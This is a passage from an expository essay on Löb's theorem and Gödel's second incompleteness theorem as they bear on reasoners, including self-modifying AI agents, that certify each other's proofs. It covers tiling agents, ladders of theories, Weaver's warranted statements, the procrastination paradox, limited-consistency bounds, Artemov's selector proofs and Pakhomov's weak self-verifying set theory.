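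2. *Do the theories contain enough arithmetic?* They need much less than PA. Becker requires only elementary arithmetic, which has addition, multiplication and exponentiation but allows induction only for formulas whose quantifiers have explicit bounds. That is enough to prove the third fact used above, that B can check A's proofs. A reasoner that can carry out general arguments about programs and proofs will usually pass. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) studies "self-justifying" logics that escape by having less.

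3. *Does "provable" have its standard meaning?* The proof needs the derivability conditions, including the versions for two theories. Andrzej Mostowski defined a variant of provability that ignores any proof whose last line is 0=1. A theory can easily prove that 0=1 has no proof in this sense, but the result is worthless, because the theory might still prove some φ together with ¬φ. *Modal logics of conjunctively closed provability predicates* (2026) notes that this variant satisfies D3 and lets one combine proofs of φ and ψ into a proof of "φ and ψ". It must therefore fail D2, since no provability predicate with both D2 and D3 allows a consistent theory to prove that 0=1 is unprovable. So a reviewer has to read the definition of consistency in a certificate as well as the proof. Replacing classical logic is a less promising way out: *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness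 theorem based on non-classical logics* (2016) gives forms of the theorem that presuppose very little about the logic.

4. *Does each theory have the other's actual axioms?* Con(B) is a statement about B under a particular description, and Hamkins recalls Solomon Feferman's discovery that different descriptions of the same axioms can give consistency statements that are not equivalent. Suppose A describes B's axioms as "the items on this list, up to the point where they would become contradictory". A can prove at once that the axioms so described are consistent, and if B is consistent, they are exactly B's axioms. But no mechanical test can confirm that an item belongs on the shortened list, so A cannot check B's proofs under this description, and step 1 fails. A reasoner can also lack knowledge of its own code. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, recalls a theorem of Carlson's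 that a true theory can state that it is true and that some program lists its theorems, as long as it does not state which program. Reasoners that can read each other's source code, and their own, cannot use this escape.

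## Letting guarantees run in one direction

Two reasoners that meet all four of these assumptions can still rely on each other if the guarantees between them never form a loop. Most designs that avoid such loops grew out of a question about self-improving software. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) asked how an AI could approve building another AI that reasons as it does. The paper calls such agents "tiling" because each approves a close copy of itself, like tiles repeating across a floor.

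### A lemma on another machine's display

In one of their examples, an AI that reasons in PA comes across an automated theorem prover. The AI establishes that the prover also uses PA and displays a sentence only after completing a proof of it. The prover displays a lemma λ that would be very useful to the AI. The AI can prove □λ, but it cannot use λ. Going from □λ to λ requires reflection for λ, the implication □λ → λ, and Löb's argument turns any proof of that implication into a proof of λ itself, which is the work the AI hoped to avoid.

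MIRI's *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014), an interview with the mathematician Nik Weaver, has a more frustrating version. An engineer has an idea for proving that a spaceship will not blow up, but the details are tedious, so the engineer writes a program to fill them in. The program reports success. If the engineer reasons within a fixed set of axioms, they now know that a proof exists, but not that the ship is safe. They still have to check the proof line by line, although they already know that every line will pass.

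When a proof is finished, the prover can hand it over for the AI to check, and the only loss is time. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes something similar for self-modifying programs, requiring each modification to carry a proof. But an AI deciding whether to build another AI has to judge proofs that nobody has found yet.

### Why each successor is weaker than its builder

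The builder is an AI deciding whether to approve a second AI, the successor. The successor's code lets it take an action only after it has proved, in its own theory S, that the action is safe. The builder can read this code, so it can prove that if the successor takes an action a, then □_S safe(a), meaning that S proves a is safe. To approve the successor, the builder must then derive safe(a) from □_S safe(a).

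A successor adds little if the builder can predict and check each of its actions, so Yudkowsky and Herreshoff let the builder reason about those actions only in general. The builder must then prove □_S safe(a) → safe(a) for every action the successor might take. If S is the builder's own theory, Löb's theorem allows this only for actions that the builder can already prove safe, so one dangerous action among the possibilities blocks approval.

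A weaker S removes the difficulty. Suppose "safe" means that some bad event never happens, and a computer can check for the event at any given moment. If S is consistent, its safety proofs are then correct, so a builder that uses PA+5 can approve a successor that uses PA+4. That successor can approve one that uses PA+3, and so on. After five handovers, the current AI uses PA and can approve only successors that use systems weaker than PA.

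Starting with a stronger theory only postpones the end of the line. A builder that uses the union of all the theories PA+n can give its successor PA+n for any n, even a billion, but it has to pick one n, and each later successor must use a smaller one. Logicians extend the sequence of theories past this union by numbering them with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers into the infinite. But every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so every such line of successors still ends.

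"Weaker" here refers only to which theorems a system can prove. The successor may have faster hardware and a much better search method, but the theorems it cannot prove can still matter. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut, and the player always wins eventually. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. PA with added reflection for its own theorems, including those about an arbitrary number, can prove the general statement. A successor without the added reflection could not justify a plan that depends on that statement.

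Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted proofs because small risks add up over many self-modifications. If each modification had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, a hundred modifications would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one. A proof from true axioms carries no such risk per step, and the inside of a computer chip is predictable enough for proofs to apply. They said a realistic AI would work very differently from the agents in their paper. A critic in the discussion of the draft replied that their model might be one of ten billion equally likely models of AI, which would make work on it a poor use of effort. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff argued by comparison with chess that someone who cannot say how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power does not understand the game well enough to build a limited player. This is a reasonable defence of studying the problem, but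 it does not show that real systems will meet the same obstacle, and the paper leaves open how self-modifying agents that reason with probabilities should make decisions.

### Ladders

If an arrangement needs only a fixed number of levels, a ladder of increasingly strong theories is enough. Suppose a planner uses PA+2, a supervisor PA+1 and a worker PA. The planner can prove the other two consistent, and the supervisor can prove the worker consistent. When the worker reports that it has proved that a program never crashes, the supervisor and the planner can both rely on the report without seeing the proof.

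Guarantees do not run down the ladder, so the worker cannot accept a result just because the planner has proved it. Even the complete proof is sometimes not enough, because it may use Con(PA+1), which is not among the worker's axioms. The planner can still give the worker instructions, but the worker cannot verify the reasons for them. A ladder therefore suits an organisation in which results go up to a stronger checker, but it suits peers poorly.

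### Trusting a peer one level down

As in the earlier example, two copies of PA+1 can rely on each other's results from PA alone. Con(PA) is enough to justify this when the result claims that some checkable event never happens. For theorems of every form, both machines would also need reflection for PA as extra axioms, but each would still rely only on what the other proved from PA alone.

Suppose machines A and B have checked each other's code and know that each labels its reports correctly. Program P is a component of a larger program Q.

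| Report | What the proof relies on | Response |
|---|---|---|
| From B: PA proves that P never divides by zero | The axioms of PA | A accepts the result |
| From A: PA+1 proves that Q never crashes | The result about P, which A accepted from B | B refuses |
| From A: PA proves that Q never crashes | B's PA proof about P, joined to A's PA proof that Q never crashes if P never divides by zero | B accepts the result |
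| From A: PA+1 proves that a certain equation has no solution | The axiom Con(PA) | B refuses, unless A sends the whole proof |

B refuses the second report because accepting it would require Con(PA+1), which B cannot prove. B accepts the third report, which has the same conclusion, because A started from the fact that PA proves the result about P, rather than from its own acceptance of that result, and joined the two PA proofs by D2. So a machine in this arrangement should record what PA proves separately from what it has accepted, and pass on the former whenever it can.

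The fourth result depends on Con(PA) itself, so relabelling cannot help. But B has the same axioms as A and can check the full proof, though it cannot rely on a proof it has not seen.

The third report is slightly worrying because A's "PA" label depends on B's earlier label, and later labels may depend on A's. B can still prove that all the labels are correct by induction on the order of the reports, because the first label cannot have relied on an earlier one. This argument would fail if the exchange had no beginning.

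Upgrading both machines to PA+2 lets the refused results in the table pass, but unseen results that depend on the new axiom do not.

### Acting on what is provably provable

Another approach keeps one theory throughout and changes the conditions for acting. Participants at MIRI's December 2013 workshop discussed a simple rule that Weaver had suggested. An AI that reasons in PA may take an action X if it has proved safe(X), □safe(X), □□safe(X), or any longer sentence of this form.

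This lets the AI use the lemma on the display. Suppose the AI can prove λ → safe(X). By D1, it can also prove □(λ → safe(X)). It gets □λ from the display, and by D2 the two together give □safe(X). The AI may now take the action. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the AI has proved neither λ nor safe(X).

Someone who trusts PA can see from outside why the rule is safe. If PA proves □□safe(X), and PA proves no false Σ₁ sentence, then PA proves □safe(X). By the same reasoning it proves safe(X), and the action is safe. The assumption about Σ₁ sentences is essential. Under Weaver's rule, an AI that used the unsound theory U from earlier could do anything, because U proves of every sentence that it is provable. Weaver's rule is more convenient than the ladder but requires a stronger assumption, since a builder on the ladder needs only consistency for simple safety claims.

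The rule also requires the AI to know how many boxes there are. Suppose the prover displays λ once it has proved λ, □λ, □□λ or any longer sentence in the series, without showing which. The AI learns that PA proves one of these sentences but cannot tell which, so no clause of the rule applies. If the display shows the number of boxes along with λ, the AI can add one box for its own reading of the display and act. Similarly, a prover that learns λ from a display showing 1584 boxes has to show at least 1585.

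An AI cannot safely replace the counting with a single sentence ψ, meant to cover every case at once, that PA proves equivalent to "X is safe, or ψ is provable". The diagonal lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists, and unfolding it seems to give the whole series: X is safe, or it is provable that X is safe, and so on. PA proves □ψ → ψ, because □ψ is one of the two ways for ψ to hold. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves ψ whatever X is, so an AI that acted on ψ would approve every action, however dangerous.

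### The endless chain of thesis advisors

A parable from the time of the workshop shows why the number matters. A young mathematician mentions a surprising theorem. When someone asks for the proof, the mathematician says the theorem came from a thesis advisor, who uses exactly the same system of reasoning and states only theorems with carefully checked proofs. The advisor got it from another advisor and trusted it for the same reasons, and so on back through an infinite past. Everyone in the chain has made sure that the previous person was reliable, but nobody has ever proved the theorem.

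A chain like this could deliver 0=1 as easily as a true theorem. We can't count on an advisor to notice the mistake, even over an infinite history, because the advisors stand for fixed programs that do only what the story describes. The problem matters even though real history is finite, because ordinary mathematics can describe infinite chains, and PA or ZFC can formalize the description. If a rule of trust led from such a chain to a false theorem, we might be able to turn the story into a finite proof of 0=1.

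Some quantity must therefore decrease with each step back through the chain, and when it reaches zero, someone in the chain must have proved the theorem. On a ladder, that quantity is the strength of the theory. Under Weaver's rule, it is the number on the display, so the theory can stay the same. Anyone who hears a theorem with the number 1585 can find the advisor who proved it by going back at most 1585 advisors.

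### Warranted statements and longer lines of successors

Weaver thought the simple rule was insufficient. Suppose the engineer cannot settle a certain conjecture, but can prove that the spaceship is safe if the conjecture is true, and that a proof of its safety exists if the conjecture is false. The engineer has proved neither that the ship is safe nor that its safety is provable, so the rule does not let them build it.

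Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) deals with this by adding to PA a predicate W(φ), "φ is warranted", which means that one can assert φ with perfect rational justification. Both φ and the existence of a proof of φ imply W(φ). Both of the engineer's cases therefore lead to "it is warranted that the ship is safe", and if the engineer may act on warranted statements, the ship can fly. Weaver describes these systems as effectively verifying their own soundness, provided they are arithmetically sound. The word "effectively" matters because the agent can conclude that whatever it proves is warranted, but still not that it is true.

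The predicate also gives a way to build successors. In the MIRI interview, Weaver considers an agent that acts on a statement with nine W's in front of it ("it is warranted that it is warranted that ..."). This agent can build a successor that needs at most eight. If the successor proves the statement with eight W's, the builder knows that a proof exists, so the statement with nine holds, which is enough for the builder to act. Each successor needs fewer W's than its builder, so the line of successors must eventually end.

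To continue it forever, Weaver replaces the nine with κ, a symbol for an "infinite" whole number, and the successors use κ−1, κ−2 and so on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had used a related device called parametric polymorphism. Their theory T adds to PA a constant κ whose value T cannot determine, and an axiom for each formula φ:

κ > 0 → (□_T φ(κ) → φ(κ−1))

Under T's new axioms, anything T proves about κ also holds for κ−1, as long as κ is not zero. When κ is 0, these axioms are trivially true. If all of T's axioms are true when κ is n, then everything T proves is also true when κ is n, which is what the new axioms require when κ is n+1. By induction, T's axioms are true for every finite κ, so T is consistent.

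An agent can use T by acting at time t only if it can prove that no disaster will happen up to time t+κ. The successor it builds, acting at time t+1, has to prove the same up to t+1+κ. When the builder relies on the successor's proof, the axiom lowers κ by one, which leaves t+κ, the bound the builder needs. (If κ is 0, the builder has to check only the present moment.) Every agent in the line uses the same theory, and since T's theorems hold for every finite κ, an outside observer can conclude that there will never be a disaster. It is much less clear what the agent itself would mean by κ. Weaver preferred this approach to the alternatives, but felt the problem description was missing something essential.

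Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction is an endless chain of theories, each proving the next one sound. As in the chain built on ZFC's consistency, each theory's guarantee about the next depends on a condition on n. Fallenstein notes that the theories in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain are consistent but unsound. If the condition is that n codes no contradiction in ZF, the first theory proves that some n does code one. It would be odd to give an AI a false belief about set theory so that it could trust its successors.

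Weaver suspected that every endless solution would need some nonstandard element like these, unless the problem changed. Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong later proved a theorem that makes this precise. The underlying worry is that if an agent can hand its goal to a duplicate, the duplicate may do the same.

### The procrastination paradox

In one thought experiment, there is a button and an endless sequence of agents, one for each moment in time. Each agent's goal is that it or some later agent presses the button. Every agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it.

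Suppose each agent trusts the proofs of the next. The next agent will either press the button or leave it. If it leaves it, then by the rule it has proved that some later agent will press it, and the current agent trusts that proof. Either way, the current agent concludes that somebody will press the button later, so it leaves the button alone. Every agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, and they have all proved something false.

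This is the thesis-advisor story with time reversed. Each agent relies on the next, and none of them has to do the work. The reasoning has an inductive step but no base case.

Agents that use plain PA, without trust in their successors, do press the button. For them, "a later agent will press the button" amounts to "for some later agent, PA does not prove this same statement about the agents after it". Like Gödel's sentence that denies its own provability, this statement is equivalent to Con(PA). PA cannot prove Con(PA), so every agent presses the button immediately.

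A finite ladder gives a result in between. The last agent uses PA and has no successor. If PA is consistent, this agent cannot prove that a later agent will press the button, so it presses the button itself. The agent before it uses PA+1, which proves PA consistent, so it can predict this and leave the button alone. Each earlier agent can do the same, and the button stays unpressed until the last possible moment. The goal is met, but a designer who cares about speed would have to include speed in the goal.

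The paradox extends beyond proofs. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes a similar outcome for agents that use idealised devices to predict programs that can themselves consult those devices.

### Theories that assert one another's truth

The designs so far mostly rely on trust in another system's consistency or safety. Alexander studies families of theories that assert much more about one another, and finds that what is possible again depends on the order of trust. The language is that of arithmetic plus an operator for each theory Tᵢ, read as "Tᵢ proves that". Tᵢ asserts the truth of Tⱼ if it has, for every φ, the axiom "if Tⱼ proves that φ, then φ". Tᵢ can also state a code for Tⱼ, which identifies a program that lists Tⱼ's theorems.

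A true theory that asserts its own truth cannot also specify its own program. The diagonal lemma needs a formula about the codes of sentences. The operator "Tᵢ proves that" is not such a formula, so a theory cannot use it directly to build a self-referring sentence. If the theory specifies its own program, however, it can replace the operator with "this program will print the sentence with code x", and Löb's argument then applies.

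Alexander arranges the theories in an order that is well-founded, which means that no path downwards goes on forever, and constructs two kinds of family whose members are all true:

- Every theory states the code of every theory, including its own, and asserts the truth of the theories strictly below it.
- Every theory asserts its own truth as well as the truth of those below it. It states the codes of those below it, but of the others, itself included, it says only that some code exists.

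Suppose a supervisor sits above two peers, neither of which ranks above the other. In the first kind of family, all three can have an exact description of how the others work. The supervisor can assert that both peers prove only truths, but neither peer asserts this about the other. In the second kind, each peer can also assert that it proves only truths itself, but it has no exact description of its own code.

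Alexander shows that both constructions fail when the order is not well-founded, provided the theories can express statements about computable ordinals (the ordinals whose order a program can compute) and prove a few elementary facts about them. Without this vocabulary, some orders with endless descents allow both kinds of family. Otherwise, arithmetic with a truth predicate could define which orders are well-founded, and that property is too complex for it to define. This argument proves that such orders exist but does not produce an example, so an engineer who wants to build a family still needs a well-founded order.

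### Can trust stay outside the logic?

One critic of the 2013 work denies that there was ever an obstacle. The symbols of a logic L refer to things in the world only through some interpretation, and no logic can guarantee that its own interpretation is right. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reason flawlessly and still reach wrong conclusions about the game. Any reasoner that acts on its own proofs already relies on its logic and its interpretation, much as people rely on past experience without a proof that the future will resemble it. According to the critic, a reasoner can rely on proofs in L from other sources in the same way, and revise its logic or its interpretation if experience contradicts them. The critic accepts Löb's theorem and the proofs in the paper, but thinks a definition of trust is faulty if it implies that a reasoner cannot trust itself.

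A defender of the paper asked what such an agent would do differently. If its reliance on L becomes an axiom, "L is sound", the agent now reasons in a stronger logic, L′. It can trust agents that use L but not agents that use L′, so it still trusts only agents whose logic is weaker than its own. An axiom stating that the logic containing it is sound would make that logic inconsistent. If the reliance never enters the agent's reasoning or its rules for acting, it is hard to see how it could lead the agent to approve a successor it would otherwise have rejected.

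The critic suggested that both agents could reason in L′ and accept only proofs in L. The defender answered that the successor would then have to act on L alone, making it weaker than its builder. If the builder had to justify its own actions in L too, it could not justify building the successor. By this point the critic was using "trust" to mean accepting another agent's proofs, while the defender meant handing over a task that matters. The defender later conceded that it had been a mistake to insist on a definition that forces the obstacle, and that the paper had claimed only that Löb's theorem seems to block the naive design.

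The difficulty remains even if we call the reliance a belief. The philosopher Schwarz argues that even a non-mechanical mind cannot consistently believe that its beliefs are consistent if it is aware of what it believes.

But the critic has a point about the lemma on the display. People who trust PA could program an AI to add to its lemmas whatever a verified PA prover displays. The AI would follow this rule without having an axiom that the rule is safe. Since every added lemma is already a theorem of PA, the AI would remain as reliable as PA. Choosing successors is harder. To show that a successor with the same rule will act safely, the AI would need to prove that the rule admits only truths, and Löb's theorem again prevents this. Its programmers could also give it a fixed rule for approving successors, such as "build only machines that act on PA proofs". But the judgement would then be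 theirs, and the AI would have no grounds of its own for extending it to a design they had not foreseen.

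## Guaranteeing less than full consistency

One-way guarantees suit a builder and its successor better than they suit two equals. Equals can still certify each other if each guarantees less than the other's full consistency, or if both are too weak for Gödel's theorem to apply.

### Consistency up to a length limit

Let Con_B(n) be the sentence "No proof in B of at most n binary digits ends in a contradiction." Only finitely many strings are that short, so if B is consistent, any theory with basic arithmetic can prove Con_B(n) by checking them all. A can therefore prove Con_B(n), and B can prove Con_A(n), for any n the designers choose.

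The argument against loops fails here because going around the loop raises the limit on proof length. Suppose B has proved Con_A(n). If A had a contradiction of length n, B could verify it and so contradict its own certificate. But the verification has to include A's proof, so the contradiction in B would be longer than n. A can therefore conclude that it has no contradiction up to length n only if B has none up to some larger length m, which a certificate for B up to n does not establish.

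A limited certificate can still be useful. Suppose program P takes an input of 100 binary digits and stops after a few hundred steps, and B reports a 400,000-digit proof that P never crashes. If P did crash on some input, B could also prove that by writing out the run, which might take 500,000 digits. Together, the two proofs would give a contradiction about 900,000 digits long. If A has proved Con_B(1,000,000), it can therefore conclude that P never crashes, without reading B's proof or trying all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. But the certificate doesn't help with a program that runs indefinitely, because a crash might come so late that the record of the run would exceed the limit.

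A proof of Con_T(n), the statement that T has no proof of 0=1 of length at most n, has exponential length if it checks every string. In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether T has much shorter proofs of Con_T(n), and showed that any such proof must have length at least n^ε for some fixed ε > 0. Pudlák found in the 1980s that for a wide class of theories, including PA and ZF, the shortest proofs grow only polynomially with n (Pudlák 2016, *Incompleteness in the finite domain*). These proofs define truth for formulas short enough to occur in a proof of length at most n, then show that every line of such a proof is true in this sense and that 0=1 is not, so they don't have to check each string.

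The lower bound comes from δ(n), a limited version of Gödel's sentence: "This sentence has no T-proof of length at most n." If δ(n) had such a proof, checking it within T would lead to a proof of a contradiction not much longer than n. This reasoning can be formalized briefly in T, so a very short proof of limited consistency would yield a proof of δ(n) short enough to make δ(n) false. For one common proof system, Pudlák reports a stronger lower bound, proportional to n/log² n.

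*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains how Gödel's second theorem follows from the lower bound. If T proved "for every n, Con_T(n)", substituting a particular n would give a proof of Con_T(n) of length roughly log n, because the numeral for n has about log n digits. For large n this is less than n^ε, which contradicts the lower bound.

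The table shows how the cost grows. It sets the unknown constants to 1 and assumes, purely for illustration, that the polynomial is n².

| Limit n | At least (n/log² n) | Short proof, if quadratic | Strings of length n to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 million | about 10³⁰¹ |
| 1 million | 2,500 | 1 trillion | about 10 to the power 301,030 |
| 1 billion | 1.1 million | 10¹⁸ | about 10 to the power 301 million |

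With these figures, a certificate for n = 1 million is as long as a million proofs of the greatest permitted length. Reading the peer's proofs would take less work until the peer had supplied more than a million of them. Pudlák's later paper *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) states that a program can write out the certificate in polynomial time, so nobody has to search for it.

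#### When the peer uses a different theory

These bounds concern a theory's proofs about itself, so they apply directly to two copies of one theory. For two different theories, the bounds depend on how the theories are related.

- If A proves Con(B) outright, as PA+1 does for PA, it gets each Con_B(n) by substitution, in about log n digits.
- ZF can certify ZFC at polynomial cost. Gödel's method turns a contradiction in ZFC into one in ZF that is only polynomially longer, so ZF can use its certificate for itself with a larger limit.
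- For T certifying T + Con(T), Pudlák's 2020 paper knows only the exponential check of every string, and Pudlák conjectures that no polynomial proofs exist. A proof of the conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP, so it is likely to be very hard to find.

If Pudlák is right, PA+1 can certify PA with very short proofs, but PA can certify PA+1 only up to tiny limits. Some theories stronger than PA are easier for PA to certify. Freund and Pakhomov's *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) considers PA with an added axiom called slow consistency, which PA cannot prove but which is weaker than Con(PA). PA has polynomial-length proofs of this theory's limited consistency.

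### Certifying only the axioms a proof used

A guarantee can limit the axioms a proof uses instead of the proof's length. Each proof in PA uses only finitely many axioms, and Andrzej Mostowski showed that PA proves the consistency of every finite set of its own axioms. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) uses a stronger fact: PA also proves reflection for each finite set F of its axioms, meaning that it proves "if φ follows from F, then φ" for any sentence φ.

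This gives two copies of PA a practical way to share results. In the earlier example, a prover displayed a lemma λ, and an AI could not infer λ from "PA proves λ". If the prover also displays the list of axioms it used, the AI can prove reflection for that list and then prove λ, without seeing the rest of the proof. This works in both directions. It also works for copies of PA+1, so the machines that earlier needed a whole proof to accept each other's results need only the list of axioms.

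Löb's theorem allows this because the guarantee still runs from a stronger theory to a weaker one, as in a ladder of theories. The weaker theory is part of the peer's own theory, and the peers can choose a part large enough for each result. They cannot have one proof that covers every list, since that would prove Con(PA). Each new list may therefore need a new proof of reflection, and a prover that reports only "PA proves λ" gets no benefit.

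### Artemov's selector proofs

Although PA cannot prove that all its finite parts are consistent, it can prove that it has a proof for each of them. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, makes this the basis of a new definition of a consistency proof. Let F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on be a series of sentences. A selector proof of the series has two parts:

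- a program, the selector, that takes any n and outputs a PA proof of F(n);
- a single PA proof, the verifier, that the selector's output is correct for every n.

For consistency, F(n) is the statement that n does not code a PA proof of 0=1. Given a PA proof D, the selector finds the most complex formula in D and defines truth for formulas up to that complexity. PA can define truth up to any fixed level of complexity, but not for all formulas at once. The selector then outputs a proof that every line of D is true under this definition and that 0=1 is not. PA can prove that this method always works.

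Artemov's simplest example is the union of all the theories PA+n. Any proof in the union uses only axioms of some PA+n. Since Con(PA+n) is an axiom of the union, the union proves that this proof does not end in 0=1.

PA therefore proves "for every n, PA proves F(n)". To get from there to "for every n, F(n)", which is Con(PA), PA would also need to prove that every F(n) it proves is true. It could do this if every proof the selector produced used axioms from one fixed finite set, because PA can prove that any F(n) provable from such a set is true. But Artemov's selector needs more and more induction axioms as the formulas in D become more complex. *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025), also by Artemov, therefore distinguishes compact selector proofs, which stay within a finite set of axioms, from non-compact ones. Gödel's theorem rules out only compact selector proofs of consistency.

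#### The dispute

Mathematicians say that PA proves the principle of complete induction, although this is an infinite series of theorems, one for each formula, and the textbook proof is a recipe for proving each one. Artemov argues that if a recipe counts as a proof there, it should also count as a proof of consistency. In a 2025 paper, Artemov added that the consistency series and Con(PA) are not equivalent in PA, because adding the series to PA yields no new theorems, while adding Con(PA) does.

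Chow (2019), in *Forward*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, replied that weaker substitutes for Con(PA) were already well known and saw no new philosophical insight in this one. On the same list, Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, used suggestions from Albert Visser to make a more damaging argument about the statement "for every n, T proves that n does not code a contradiction in T". If T is consistent, each instance is a true calculation, which T can prove. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including each instance. Weak arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves the statement for every theory with basic arithmetic, even an inconsistent one such as PA with the extra axiom 0=1.

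Artemov called this a misunderstanding, because the original paper had rejected that statement as an account of consistency. Heck replied that the paper's only objection was that the argument for the statement assumed PA to be sound, an assumption Heck's argument does not make.

Heck's reasoning also gives a selector. If n does not code a contradiction, the selector outputs the calculation; otherwise, it derives the required sentence from the contradiction. This meets the formal definition, but it would succeed even if PA were inconsistent, so Artemov also requires the informal argument mentioned earlier, that D cannot end in 0=1. Critics can fairly object that the formal certificate alone then does not settle whether a theory has proved its consistency. Artemov replies that Gödel's theorem needs a similar judgement, since someone has to decide that Con(PA) expresses consistency and Rosser's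 version does not.

Contrary to another objection, Artemov's standard does not make every true statement about all numbers provable. PA can verify each instance by calculation, but it must also verify the selector. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently found that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA+1, even though each instance is true and provable.

Grobner distinguishes three things a theory may have, which people in the dispute tend to conflate: a program that produces proofs of all the instances, a program that does so by certifying the axioms each derivation uses, and a proof of the single sentence Con(T). Gödel's theorem rules out only the last. Grobner also finds the mathematical core of the weakest of the three in Pudlák's 1980s work on limited consistency.

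#### What selector proofs offer two peers

Whether selector proofs deserve the name "consistency proofs" matters less for two peers, because Gadsby shows exactly what they achieve. T has a selector proof of W's consistency exactly when basic arithmetic proves Con(T) → Con(W), a result Gadsby credits to Aleksandar Ignjatović. A selector proof yields the implication because, if T is consistent and proves each instance, then each instance is true, so W is consistent. Conversely, given the implication, the selector can use Heck's two cases.

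A selector proof therefore gives the same guarantee as a dashed arrow in the earlier diagrams. ZF and ZFC can give each other selector proofs, and so can PA and PA with slow consistency, even though the latter is stronger than PA, but PA and PA+1 cannot. Artemov rejects the kind of selector that Gadsby's general argument produces, but in practice there is usually a method for turning a contradiction in W into one in T, and this gives a selector that meets the stricter standard. For two copies of one theory, either kind of selector establishes only Con(T) → Con(T).

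### Reasoners that cannot prove there is always a next number

Some theories prove their own consistency in the standard sense, but they are surprisingly weak. Dropping induction does not weaken a theory enough to allow this. Robinson arithmetic (Q) is roughly PA without induction and cannot even prove that addition is associative, yet Pudlák showed that no consistent theory with listable axioms that contains Q proves its own consistency. Pakhomov (2019), in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*, notes that the result extends to arithmetics that prove every number has a successor, even if sums and products might not always exist in them.

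Dan Willard's self-verifying arithmetics give up that last principle. They do not include the claim that there is a largest number, but they cannot prove that there isn't one. Willard used the diagonal lemma to obtain some of their axioms, so the theories have a self-referring sentence built in. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* says such systems are hard to extend, mainly because of theorems like Pudlák's.

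Pakhomov wanted a more natural example and found one in set theory. The theory H has three groups of axioms:

- Sets with the same members are equal.
- From any set, one can separate out the members that satisfy a given formula.
- A function assigns to each set the first stage at which it could appear if sets are built up in layers from the empty set.

H⁺ is H with added axioms stating that 0 exists, that 1 exists, and so on for each particular number. H⁺ still does not prove that every number has a successor.

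H⁺ proves its own consistency, and even H proves H⁺ consistent. Any proof in H⁺ uses only finitely many of the existence axioms, so some finite collection of sets satisfies every axiom in the proof. A contradiction cannot hold in that collection, so the proof does not end in one. The collection may have to be larger than the proof's code by a tower of exponentials, and H cannot show that such large objects exist. Pakhomov therefore carries out the argument in elementary arithmetic, for numbers small enough that the tower exists. A separate theorem shows that whatever elementary arithmetic proves about all such numbers, H proves about all of its own numbers.

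Without successors, much ordinary reasoning fails. In H, two sets may have no Cartesian product, the set of all pairs with one member from each. H also cannot prove that a program that adds 1 to its input always has an output, or that two files can always be joined into a longer one. Gödel's argument relies on joining proofs into longer ones, so it also fails in H. Pakhomov also gives a version of the theory in higher-order logic, where a collection too large to be a set can still exist as a higher-order object. This version makes the reasoning more natural but still lacks successors.

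Willard's and Pakhomov's results are about a theory certifying itself, so they also apply to two machines that use the same theory. Pakhomov's theorem also gives two different theories that prove each other consistent. H proves H⁺ consistent, and H⁺ proves H consistent because every proof in H is also a proof in H⁺. H therefore certifies a stronger theory that contains it, which PA cannot do.

A machine that uses PA cannot join such a pair. Suppose H⁺ proved Con(PA). By Pakhomov's theorem, elementary arithmetic would then prove that no number whose tower exists codes a contradiction in PA. PA contains elementary arithmetic and proves that the tower exists for every number, so PA would prove its own consistency. Both machines must therefore do all their reasoning in the weak theory. If either uses PA even occasionally, the certificate no longer covers all of its conclusions.

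### Axioms that no computer can list

Two strong and sound theories can certify each other if one of them has axioms that no program can list. Karl-Georg Niebergall's example of a theory that proves its own consistency, which Cheng describes, contains such a pair. The first theory, U, is PA plus reflection for everything PA proves. The second, V, is PA plus every true sentence of the form "all numbers have property P", where P is checkable.

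V proves U consistent because Con(U) is a true sentence of this kind, and so one of V's axioms. U proves V consistent by contradiction. If V were inconsistent, PA would refute some of the true sentences that V adds to PA. Since U trusts PA, those sentences would then be false.

Niebergall's theory consists of the sentences that U and V both prove. The theory is part of both U and V, so each proves it consistent. It therefore includes the statement of its own consistency.

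The theorem about loops does not apply to this pair because V fails the first test in the earlier checklist, which requires a computer to be able to list the axioms. For the same reason, no machine can run V or Niebergall's theory.

### What a peer's certificate is worth

Some mathematicians have doubted even PA. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, recalls that the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky suspected in 2010 that PA might be inconsistent. About a year later, Edward Nelson announced a proof that PA was inconsistent, but withdrew it after Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao each found an error. Chow argues that a system's proof of its own consistency would do little to settle such doubts, because any consistency proof rests on assumptions that a doubter can also question. Artemov agrees at least that the value of a selector proof depends on how much one already trusts the theory.

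Chow's point applies fully to a copy, whose certificate is just the theory's proof about itself. A certificate from a different theory can be more useful. Suppose A has proved Con_B(n) and the certificate is wrong. A could then verify B's contradiction and derive a contradiction of its own, not much longer than the certificate and B's contradiction together. Someone with separate reasons to think that A has no contradiction that short therefore gains a reason to rely on B up to n. Someone who doubts both theories gains nothing, even if B also certifies A, because each certificate is only as reliable as the theory that proved it.

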